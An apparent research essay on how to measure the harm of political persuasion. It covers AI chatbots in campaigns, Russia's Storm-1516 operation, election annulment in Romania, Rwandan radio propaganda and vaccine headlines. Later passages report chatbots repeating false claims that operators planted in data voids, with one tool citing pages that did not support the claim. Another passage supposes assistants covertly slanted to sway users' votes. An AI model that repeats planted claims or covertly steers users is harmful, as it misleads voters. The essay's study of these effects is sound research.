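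Contact earlier in the year appeared more effective when researchers measured it immediately, averaging 2.1 points, although the interval just included zero. In the studies with a later follow-up, the average effect at follow-up was −0.6 points, also indistinguishable from zero. A chatbot experiment that ends in the spring could therefore give a badly misleading forecast for November, and an estimate of persistence from a quiet period may be too high for the final weeks of a campaign.

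Kalla and Broockman argue that most voters already learn what they want to know from a party label, and that by the autumn the news has covered the remaining arguments. They found an average effect of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0) in ballot measures, where no party label appears, which fits this explanation. The average effect in party primaries was 4.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4. On this evidence, an AI campaign would have its best chance of changing votes in a referendum.

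There are exceptions in general elections as well. The canvassing organisation Working America used early experiments to find groups of voters who responded to its arguments, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman. Such experiments used to require a large and sophisticated campaign. A chatbot that records thousands of conversations could make them much cheaper, and this may matter more than how well it argues.

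The illustrative example looks optimistic compared with these results. A 3-point effect with 40% persistence leaves 1.2 points on election day, about nine times Kalla and Broockman's average and twice the top of their interval. At their average effect, the campaign that held 2.5 million conversations would gain 3,250 votes instead of 30,000. AI may well be more persuasive than a leaflet or a canvasser's script, as it was in the experiments, but nobody has shown this in the last weeks of a general election.

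Political advertising on social media has had similarly small effects. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the vote. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or how people felt about the candidates. One reason may be that most presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters, and many were appeals for money.

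Advertising can be worth buying even if its effect is too small to detect. A Cato Institute research brief on the same study estimates that $1,000 of additional social media advertising could have yielded at most 30 net votes, or about $33 a vote. Because 30 is an upper limit, the true price of a vote could be many times higher. Earlier research on television advertising suggests about 6 votes per $1,000, or $167 each.

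*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a real $8.9 million advertising programme against Trump in five battleground states. The programme showed advertisements for eight months to voters whom the campaign considered persuadable, and had no average effect on turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the fall was no larger than its standard error. Public records show who voted but not for whom, so the turnout data can't show whether anyone switched candidates.

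High engagement doesn't guarantee an effect either. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan et al., 2024) reports three British trials in which advertisements with wide reach and fairly high engagement did not increase registrations.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign with a fixed budget needs to know what each additional vote costs. Chen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video, tried to estimate this, including the cost of getting people's attention. They followed an older theory of public opinion in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion test only whether people accept a message once they have received it.

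In one of their experiments, both the chatbot and a video raised support for a policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points some weeks later. They used the later figure. For the chatbot, they paid to recruit people on Meta's platforms and on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. For the video, they used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
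|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all of the expense was recruitment, so free AI would lower the cost per persuaded voter by only $1.

Recruiting through Prolific was the cheapest method but the hardest to expand, because Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and produce about 21,000 votes.

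The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on how much of each effect would remain outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if people saw it as an ordinary YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot. With the median answer, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost roughly seven to ten times as much.

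It is reasonable to treat conversations and video ads somewhat differently, because someone who types a reply is paying attention and someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But the recruitment tests counted a conversation after one message, whereas the typical participant in the experiments took four turns. Counting only people who sent two messages raises the cost of the $1 offer from $53 to about $73. The people recruited through Meta also seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific, where the 5-point effect was measured.

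A bigger difficulty is that the "persuaded voters" in this calculation had come to agree that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, but had not changed their vote. If a chatbot conversation changed candidate choice only as much as the average contact in Kalla and Broockman's analysis, a vote would cost about $1,800 to $2,800. That comparison probably understates the chatbot's effect, since most of those contacts were much less engaging than a conversation. Still, the choice between the two effects changes the estimated cost almost fortyfold, so the framework is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its dollar figures.

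### AI campaigning up to the 2026 midterms

American campaigns began using AI to hold text conversations with voters on a noticeable scale in 2026. Convos, a company that sells the service, worked on about 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, mostly to learn what voters care about but sometimes to change their minds.

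The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant built with Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people and that just over 10,000 had replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). If every reply had led to a conversation with a 3-point effect that did not fade, Taylor would have gained about 300 votes. At 10 points, which is conceivable for undecided voters in a low-profile race, she would have gained about 1,000 votes in an election she won easily.

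Fewer than 1% of the people texted in Wisconsin replied. Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The Meta advertisement in the study by Chen and colleagues also led to conversations with just under 1% of the people who saw it. Vector estimates that its response rate is higher, at 5 to 10%, and that 10 to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which would mean long conversations with 0.5% to 2% of recipients. All the texting figures come from organisations with an interest in making the technology look successful.

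They are also counts of contact, with no control group, so they don't show whether anybody voted differently. Withholding the texts from a random set of voters would not be enough to solve this. If 1% of recipients reply and the conversation changes their vote by 3 points, the average effect across all recipients is 0.03 points. Detecting that would take about 44 million people in each group, by the formula used for the 2016 studies.

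A campaign could instead wait until people reply, then randomly assign half of them to a persuasive conversation and half to a neutral one. With Wisconsin's 10,000 replies, this design could detect an effect of about 2.8 points if everyone answered a survey afterwards. A campaign that already runs the software could afford this, but it would have to give up half of its chances to persuade.

Experiments with neutral voting assistants have measured effects on knowledge more successfully than effects on votes. Macdonald (2026) reports for the University of Toronto that a chatbot explaining party positions to Canadians improved their understanding but had little effect on their party preference or voting intention. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californians a chatbot with official information about the state's November 2024 ballot measures. Compared with a traditional digital guide, it helped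 them answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident.

An AI voter guide tested on 2,474 people in California and Texas seemed to affect its users' choices. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that users became more likely to say they would vote, and that their chosen candidates matched their policy views more closely. Such a guide could change many individual votes and still produce a vote shift close to zero in the scaling formula, because the people it moved in one direction could offset those it moved in the other.

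### Whether attention is still the bottleneck

One reading of this evidence is that AI has made persuasion better and cheaper but hasn't made it easier to reach people, which is what limits campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI beat expert human persuaders, but even they note that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so the number of people reached can matter more for mass persuasion. When only about 1% of people reply, a campaign would gain more by doubling that share than by making an already persuasive chatbot somewhat better.

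The opposing argument is that people now start the conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research in which political questions made up between 5 and 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. It also cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is about 21 million people, far more than any texting campaign has talked to, and nobody had to pay them. In earlier surveys cited by Stanford Impact Labs, 10 to 15% of respondents used chatbots to learn about elections.

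Most of these people wanted facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer asked whom to vote for. A chatbot that answers a factual question honestly has little opportunity to persuade. But small effects could add up over a long period, as they apparently did with partisan television, and a chatbot that someone consults every day is more like a television channel than a leaflet. Fox News had a persuasion rate of 11.6%, while an effect of 0.13 points on an evenly divided electorate corresponds to about 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different methods.

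In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument shifted policy views by an average of 1 point. That average includes people who never raised the subject, so it already accounts for engagement. If 3 million people in an electorate of 10 million used one slanted assistant until election day, and it changed votes as much as it changed policy views, 30,000 votes would shift. That is the same number as in the high-attention example, but without any recruitment. The true figure would probably be much lower, because party loyalty makes votes harder to change than policy views.

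Everyday use of an AI assistant provides a ready audience mainly to the company that controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the suppliers of persuasive AI, who decide which positions their models will argue for, could gain power. A campaign or a foreign operator can't normally give instructions to somebody else's chatbot, so it still has to find people willing to answer its messages. Its other option is to plant claims online that chatbots may then repeat, as happened with the false video about James Talarico. The experiments on persuasive conversations provide no estimate of how many votes that changes.

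## Measuring harm that does not depend on changing minds

Some operators may want legislators to hear a claim so often that it seems to come from their own supporters, or want the public to stop believing anyone. A study of votes would not detect whether they had succeeded. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) argue in *State-sponsored agenda setting* that the null results on votes and attitudes after 2016 could therefore understate what such operations achieve.

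Part of their argument is that comparing people who received Russian posts with people who did not, as the Twitter studies did, can miss a rumour's effect. A successful rumour reaches both groups, because journalists and friends repeat it in their own words. If a rumour lowered a president's approval by 2 points in both groups, for example, the comparison would show no effect. This is a sound criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that the indirect effect exists.

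They also argue that an operation can affect policy without changing anyone's beliefs. They cite research on Twitter that found legislators tend to follow the topics their supporters discuss, so a legislator may respond to a rumour that fills the feed even if few people believe it. Their example is Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, who linked to the false story about Volodymyr Zelensky's yachts while attacking aid to Ukraine. But Greene had opposed that aid since 2022, so the story gave her an argument and probably didn't change her position.

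### Eleven purchases that never happened

The yacht story came from a Russian campaign that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. Like DC Weekly, the campaign hides the origin of false stories. Its operators place an invented story online, then pay influencers to spread it among people likely to believe it, and ordinary users spread it further. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska's $1.1m Cartier haul* follows one such story, in which Zelensky's wife supposedly spent $1.1 million on Fifth Avenue and got a shop employee fired. The story appeared days after she travelled to North America with her husband for a UN summit.

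According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), Ukrainian intelligence says a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools. In the first quarter of 2026, the campaign produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year earlier.

Warren and colleagues, who work at Clemson University, studied 11 stories from July 2023 to December 2024 that accused the Zelenskys of buying luxuries. These stories suited measurement because they contained words that nobody had previously connected with Zelensky. The researchers could then estimate the agenda effect, the change in what people talk about, in four steps:

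1. For each story, they chose words that a post about it would almost have to contain, such as "Bugatti" or "Cartier".
2. They counted all the posts on X each week that mentioned Zelensky or his wife, and the posts that also contained the story's words. Dividing the second number by the first gives the story's share of the conversation.
3. They compared the share in the week of release, and in each of the next four weeks, with the share in the four weeks before.
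4. They averaged the changes across the 11 stories.

The last two steps use one equation:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0 + B₁Week1 + … + B₄Week4 + error

Here yᵢₜ is the share for story i in week t, and aᵢ is that story's average before release. Each "Week" term is 1 in the named week and 0 otherwise, so B₀ is the average rise in the week of release. The method needs only counts of posts, which are much easier to get from X than the posts themselves.

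| Measure | Before release | Week of release | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X containing the story's words | Under 0.1% | +7.6 pp | +0.9 pp | +1.6 pp (not significant) |
| Posts on X suggesting that Zelensky is corrupt | 10.2% | +6.8 pp | −0.6 pp (not significant) | −0.6 pp (not significant) |
| Google searches containing the story's words | 0.1% | +5.3 pp | +2.5 pp | +0.8 pp |

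In an interview, Darren Linvill rounded the first result to "about 8%" of the conversation (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). About 75,000 posts a day on X mentioned the couple, so the rise would be about 40,000 posts in an average week. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 4 to 11 points, because there were only 11 stories.

This is much better evidence of causation than the link between retweets and Trump's polls in 2016. Trump's support could have risen for many reasons, but it is hard to think of another reason why thousands of people would suddenly mention Zelensky and Cartier together.

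The result for corruption is less secure. To test whether the false stories increased the total talk about corruption or merely replaced other accusations against Zelensky, Warren and colleagues had an OpenAI model classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts. Accusations of corruption rose from about 10% to 17%. But real events can also push corruption into the news, and the operators choose when to release their stories. If they released one when Zelensky's spending was already under discussion, the method would overestimate the story's effect.

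On 299 posts that human coders also checked, 87% of the model's accusation labels were correct, but it missed 42% of the accusations the humans found. If those rates hold for the whole sample, the true share before release was closer to 15% than 10%. The measured rise would also be too small, unless the model was unusually good at spotting Storm-1516's stories.

The Google searches also help show whether real people were taking part. The French agency VIGINUM examined 77 Storm-1516 stories and found no widespread use of bots to spread them. Warren and colleagues got similar or larger effects after removing the accounts with the fewest followers, which are the most likely to be bots. The rise in searches over the same weeks suggests that people were curious enough to look the stories up. However, the estimate for the first week is imprecise, with an interval from about 0.6 to 10 points, and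 it can't be converted into a number of people because Google publishes only relative search interest.

### What a share of attention is worth

The individual effects were brief. Talk of corruption returned to normal within a week, and the stories' own wording faded within about three weeks. An extra 6.8 percentage points in 11 of the 78 weeks averages about one more accusation per hundred posts over the whole period. Warren and colleagues correctly describe this as a 10% increase, since the starting level was about ten per hundred.

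They also estimate that Storm-1516 may have influenced 7 to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period, since it released about one story a week. This assumes that its other stories did as well as the 11 they measured, which were only 17% of its known output. Those 11 may not be typical. For example, a story about a president's new Bugatti may spread more easily than most propaganda.

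Attention is also a poor guide to harm, because every post about a story counts equally. A post denying that Zelensky bought a Bugatti adds as much to the story's share as one from a believer. Among the classified posts, those suggesting corruption outnumbered those rebutting the charge by more than 27 to one, which suggests that debunking was rare even though nearly every story had a fact-check, often within days. But people can repeat an accusation without believing it, and a true report of corruption would have produced the same kind of spike.

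To show that attention led to harm, a researcher would have to find a decision that the campaign changed. They could search legislators' speeches for the same unusual words, then check whether those who used them changed how they voted on aid. Meduza reports that JD Vance, the US vice president, repeated one of the campaign's stories, which shows that such claims reach people with power but not that any decision depended on them.

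### How researchers measure trust

Lost trust is harder to measure than the number of posts because researchers can't observe it. They usually ask people about it instead, for example by asking how confident they are that officials will count the votes accurately, with four possible answers from "very" to "not at all". They then compare average answers between groups or over time.

After an election, supporters of the winner tend to report more confidence in the count and supporters of the loser less, even if nothing about the count has changed. A fall in confidence after an influence operation could therefore come from the election result rather than the operation. Some people also use survey questions about confidence to express anger at the other party, so researchers may add questions about behaviour, such as whether someone intends to vote next time or would accept a defeat.

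Falling trust isn't always harmful, since people who stop trusting a fake news site are better off. For news, a more useful measure is discernment, the gap between how often people believe true reports and how often they believe false ones. But discernment can also miss harm. Suppose that people believe 70% of true reports and 30% of false ones, and that after months of scandals about fake news they believe 55% and 15%. Discernment would still be 40 points, and a survey of false beliefs would show an improvement, even though people would now reject 45% of true reports, up from 30%.

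In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested whether news of foreign interference lowers confidence in elections. They asked Americans to imagine a future presidential election in which a foreign country intervened for one candidate. They varied what the country did and which candidate it helped. Participants lost more faith in democracy when the country helped the other party's candidate than when it helped their own.

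An average over all voters would hide this difference. If confidence falls by 10 points on one side and 2 on the other, the average fall is 6, which describes neither group. The larger fall may also do more damage, because those voters may already be looking for a reason to reject the result. However, the scenarios were hypothetical and stated the interference as a fact. In a real election, people argue about whether interference happened, and partisans may refuse to believe that their own side had help.

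### Politicians who call true reports fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught in a real scandal can claim that the evidence is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. It counts as a harm of AI fakes even though the evidence in such a case is real.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The dividend is the difference in support for the politician between participants who read that response and those who learned of the same scandal without it.

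False denials of a scandal raised support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's party. They worked whether the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or told supporters that opponents were behind the story, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. But the denials helped mainly when participants had read about the scandal, and did little when they had watched it on video.

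That exception is reassuring only if people still think video is hard to fake. The experiments were run before convincing AI video was common, so the result may already be out of date. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that when a fake video accused James Talarico in October 2026, his spokesman blamed "AI deepfakes". He was right, but a guilty candidate could now say the same and expect many people to find it plausible.

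The false denials didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media, so a politician can escape blame without causing a drop in trust that a national survey would detect. Estimating the total harm would require counting how often politicians dismiss true reports as fake and measuring how much they gain from each denial. Counting is harder, because someone has to establish that each report was true.

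### When the warning does the damage

Some researchers argue that alarm about disinformation may cause some of the harm blamed on disinformation itself. In an essay quoted by Warren and colleagues, Olga Belogolova and three other specialists warn that fixation on foreign propaganda encourages people to see dissenters as mouthpieces for foreign spies. Eady and colleagues raised a similar worry about the belief that Russia had swung the 2016 election.

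Several experiments support the objection. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2024) found in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* that warnings about the danger of disinformation made Americans less satisfied with their democracy and more supportive of strict limits on speech. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* that warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot fake political videos, but made them more likely to disbelieve real ones.

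Even careful corrections can make people doubt true information. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and similar measures on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced belief in both false and true claims. Most of the news people see is true, so a small drop in belief in true reports could outweigh the benefit of a larger drop in belief in false ones.

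All three studies measured people's answers soon after they read a short text, and none compared the harm from a warning with the harm from the propaganda it warned about. A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups: one would see a piece of propaganda, one a news report exposing it, one both, and one neither. If trust fell only in the groups that saw the news report, the objection would hold in that case. The right response could still be to report interference more carefully, with an honest estimate of how many people it reached, rather than to stop reporting it.

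### Romania annuls an election

Romania's Constitutional Court had to decide how much weight to give election interference without an estimate of its effect. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed far behind, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The court confirmed the result on 2 December.

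Two days later, the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. They alleged that some 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu had become highly active in the two weeks before the vote, and that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. They also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The documents compared the campaign with Russian operations in neighbouring countries but included no proof that Russia had run it. On 6 December, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, the court annulled the whole election. It held that undeclared money and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

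The court did not say how many votes the campaign had moved. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so he would have missed the second round with roughly 230,000 to 350,000 fewer votes (2.5 to 3.8% of all votes cast), depending on where those votes had gone instead. A shift of that size is far larger than the 0.13 points that Kalla and Broockman found for ordinary contact in American general elections. But Georgescu was little known and ran without a party label, which makes a larger shift more plausible. The published evidence is not enough to tell whether he would have reached the second round without the campaign.

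In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu, though it is disputed whether anyone intended this. In a speech in Munich in February 2025, Vance said Romania had annulled the vote on the flimsy suspicions of an intelligence agency. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu with offences against the constitutional order and described a Russian-linked online campaign in his favour. Georgescu has denied wrongdoing, and Russia has denied interfering.

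The court's reasoning is easiest to defend as a judgment about process harm. If a candidate hides his funding, the contest is unfair whether or not the money wins him any votes, just as a runner who takes drugs is disqualified without anyone calculating how many seconds the drugs saved. The weakness of this approach is that it provides no way to decide how much unfairness justifies cancelling millions of lawful votes. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, has long advised that courts should be able to annul an election where irregularities may have affected the outcome. In January 2025 it added that such a decision should not rest only on classified intelligence.

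Annulling the election may also reduce trust, especially among the 2.1 million people who had voted for Georgescu. The authorities barred him from the repeat election in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won. A full account of the harm would have to compare the trust lost from the annulment with what Romanians would have lost if the tainted result had stood, but nobody observed the second loss.

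### A fake video and the chatbots that repeated it

The false video about Talarico appeared the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a man claiming to be a former student of Talarico's accused him of misconduct, but the real former student told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). Linvill linked the video to Storm-1516 partly because the accounts that shared it had shared earlier Storm-1516 material. X suspended the account that first posted it, but MPR News reports that copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

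The Council on Foreign Relations puts the first-day audience at more than 850,000 people. That figure probably counts views rather than people, and nobody has published how many of the viewers could vote in Texas.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether Talarico had faced such an accusation. Three repeated the falsehood: Copilot, Gemini and AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results. AI Overview also cited pages that did not mention the matter. The operators had created a data void, a subject on which no reliable information exists yet, so a tool that searched the web found little except the accusation. The operators may not have been aiming at chatbots.

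How often chatbots repeat planted claims depends heavily on the questions they are asked. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots with 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than search engines did. AI summaries on search pages left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did.

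*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites, describes a much harder test. It used only subjects that pro-Kremlin sites covered and mainstream media mostly ignored. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of those answers attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

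The two tests are compatible because NPR used stories that fact-checkers had already dealt with, while GDI looked for subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The Talarico video was more like GDI's subjects on its first day and more like NPR's after journalists had investigated it. Researchers would therefore have to record the hour of each answer. They would also have to ask each question several times, since Mistral's answers to one question about a Ukrainian village kept changing.

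An error rate still says nothing about how many people were misled. For that, a researcher would need to estimate something like this:

added false beliefs = Q × (b₁ − b₂)

Q is the number of people who asked about the accusation, b₁ is the share who believed it after using the chatbot, and b₂ is the share who would have believed it after an ordinary web search. In an invented example, if 20,000 Texans asked and 12% believed the accusation after using a chatbot, when 10% would have believed it after a search, the chatbots added 400 false beliefs. If the chatbots debunked the claim better than the search results did, the result would be negative.

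Only the companies know Q, because they hold the records of what people asked. Outside researchers could estimate the other two numbers by saving the answers and search results from the first day and showing them to randomly chosen volunteers. Some of those volunteers should watch the video first, since many people who ask about an accusation against a candidate have already heard it. The chatbot affects those people mainly by confirming or correcting what they have seen.

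Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat Texans had elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). He might have won by more without the video. Polls from before and after its release could not isolate its effect, because it was not the only false claim about him that month. A week earlier, 605 copied or nearly identical posts had helped a rumour about a hospital spread on X, according to IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026).

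## Expressing persuasion harm in deaths and money

Votes, attention and trust have no agreed monetary value. But some propaganda leads to events that courts, hospitals or stock exchanges record, and researchers have traced a few such cases from the message to a number of deaths or a sum of money. The most detailed study is of a radio station that broadcast long before AI could write propaganda.

### Radio propaganda in Rwanda

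Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized Rwanda's government, and the militias and civilians they mobilised, killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) broadcast calls for the killing. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused.

A simple comparison of places with and without reception would have been misleading, because the station's founders may have put their transmitters where they expected the most support. Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills to get around this. A hill between a transmitter and a village can block the signal, while a similar village a few kilometres away receives it clearly. His method had three steps:

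1. He used engineering software to predict, for every 90-metre square of the country, whether an ordinary radio could pick up RTLM. From this he calculated the share of each village that had reception.
2. He counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence during the genocide, in 1,065 villages.
3. He compared villages within the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for their distance from the transmitter and their own terrain. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from the hills in between.

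In simplified form, the equation was:

log(prosecutions) = b × coverage + adjustments + error

The estimate of b was about 0.5, which means a village with full reception had 62 to 69% more prosecutions than one with none. The national effect was much smaller because the average village had reception in only about a fifth of its area. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 10% of everyone prosecuted.

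The broadcasts had a larger effect on violence by organised militias, at 29%. Most of that effect came from spillovers into villages near those with reception, probably because militia leaders who had heard the broadcasts recruited people there. A study that compared only listeners with non-listeners would have missed these spillovers. Warren and colleagues raised the same objection to the Twitter studies of 2016.

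Two checks support the result. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a less extreme station, had no significant effect on prosecutions, so access to a radio signal was not enough to raise them. In a household survey, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, mainly sons, which fits the killers' more frequent targeting of men and boys.

### From perpetrators to deaths

Yanagizawa-Drott had no reliable count of deaths in each village, so he assumed that deaths were proportional to prosecutions. On that assumption, which he calls speculative, 10% of the perpetrators accounted for 10% of at least 500,000 deaths, or about 50,000. The abstract of *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa, 2009), an early draft of the same paper, gave a figure of at least 45,000 deaths, but the published abstract gives only the number of perpetrators.

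The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing, although militia cases made up only 15% of prosecutions. The station's share of deaths would be 29%, or 145,000, if deaths had followed militia violence alone, and 6.5%, or about 33,000, if they had followed violence by other civilians. Some estimates of the total death toll reach a million, which would double these death counts.

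In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) questions whether the station had much effect and argues that reception is a poor measure of listening. In Zambia and Kenya, men often carried radios to work in the fields, and Rwandans without a radio went to other people's houses to listen. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then told others what he had heard. Two villages with different reception may therefore have heard much the same broadcasts. This criticism is fair, but random errors in measuring who listened usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they would not explain why violence was higher where reception was better.

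Danning also cites research that compared whole communes and found no significant link between reception and killing. But that comparison doesn't use the differences in reception that hills create between nearby villages. RTLM's signal was best in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived, so comparing whole regions could easily hide an effect. In Danning's own test, adding reception to the model did not improve its predictions for villages left out of the analysis. This weakens the case for a large effect, but a factor can cause 10% of the violence and still explain little of the variation between villages.

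Interviews with perpetrators give stronger reason for caution. The political scientist Scott Straus spoke to 210 of them and found that most had been recruited face to face by people they knew. He also noted that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. But he found some signs that radio influenced the hard core, which is consistent with the large effect on militias.

Even if the estimate is right, some of the effect was probably not persuasion. RTLM told listeners that the government would not punish killers, threatened Hutus who refused to take part, and sometimes announced where particular victims were. A listener could act on any of this without changing his opinion of Tutsis.

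### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

A false claim about a vaccine causes a death only if someone sees it, decides against vaccination because of it, and then catches the disease and dies when the vaccine would have saved them. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the first two steps for Facebook in the United States during the first three months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout.

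MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers combined survey experiments with Facebook's own data because they could not randomly assign headlines to Facebook's users. They showed thousands of survey participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers used this to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook, then multiplied each prediction by the number of users who had viewed the link.

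Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were the most persuasive per view, but few people saw them. They had 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion total, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so there was one view for every 27 users. False claims lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points per view, so the average fall across all users was roughly 0.06 points. The study's own estimate was 0.05 points.

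Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per user, 46 times as much as flagged links did. Many came from ordinary news outlets. The most viewed, with 54.9 million views, was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. The headline was accurate, but it suggested that the vaccine had caused his death, which the article treated as uncertain.

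In an exploratory calculation, the researchers estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical links. A 2.28-point fall in vaccination intentions among 233 million people is equivalent to 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated, so 3 million missed vaccinations would mean that a little over half of them would otherwise have done so.

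That is the least certain part of the estimate, because the experiments measured only what people said they would do. The method also adds up the effects of successive views, but someone's fifth alarming headline may well have less effect than the first, and the effect of each may fade before the person becomes eligible for a vaccine. Either would make the true number lower. The true number could also be higher, because the data covered only links, not photographs, videos or comments.

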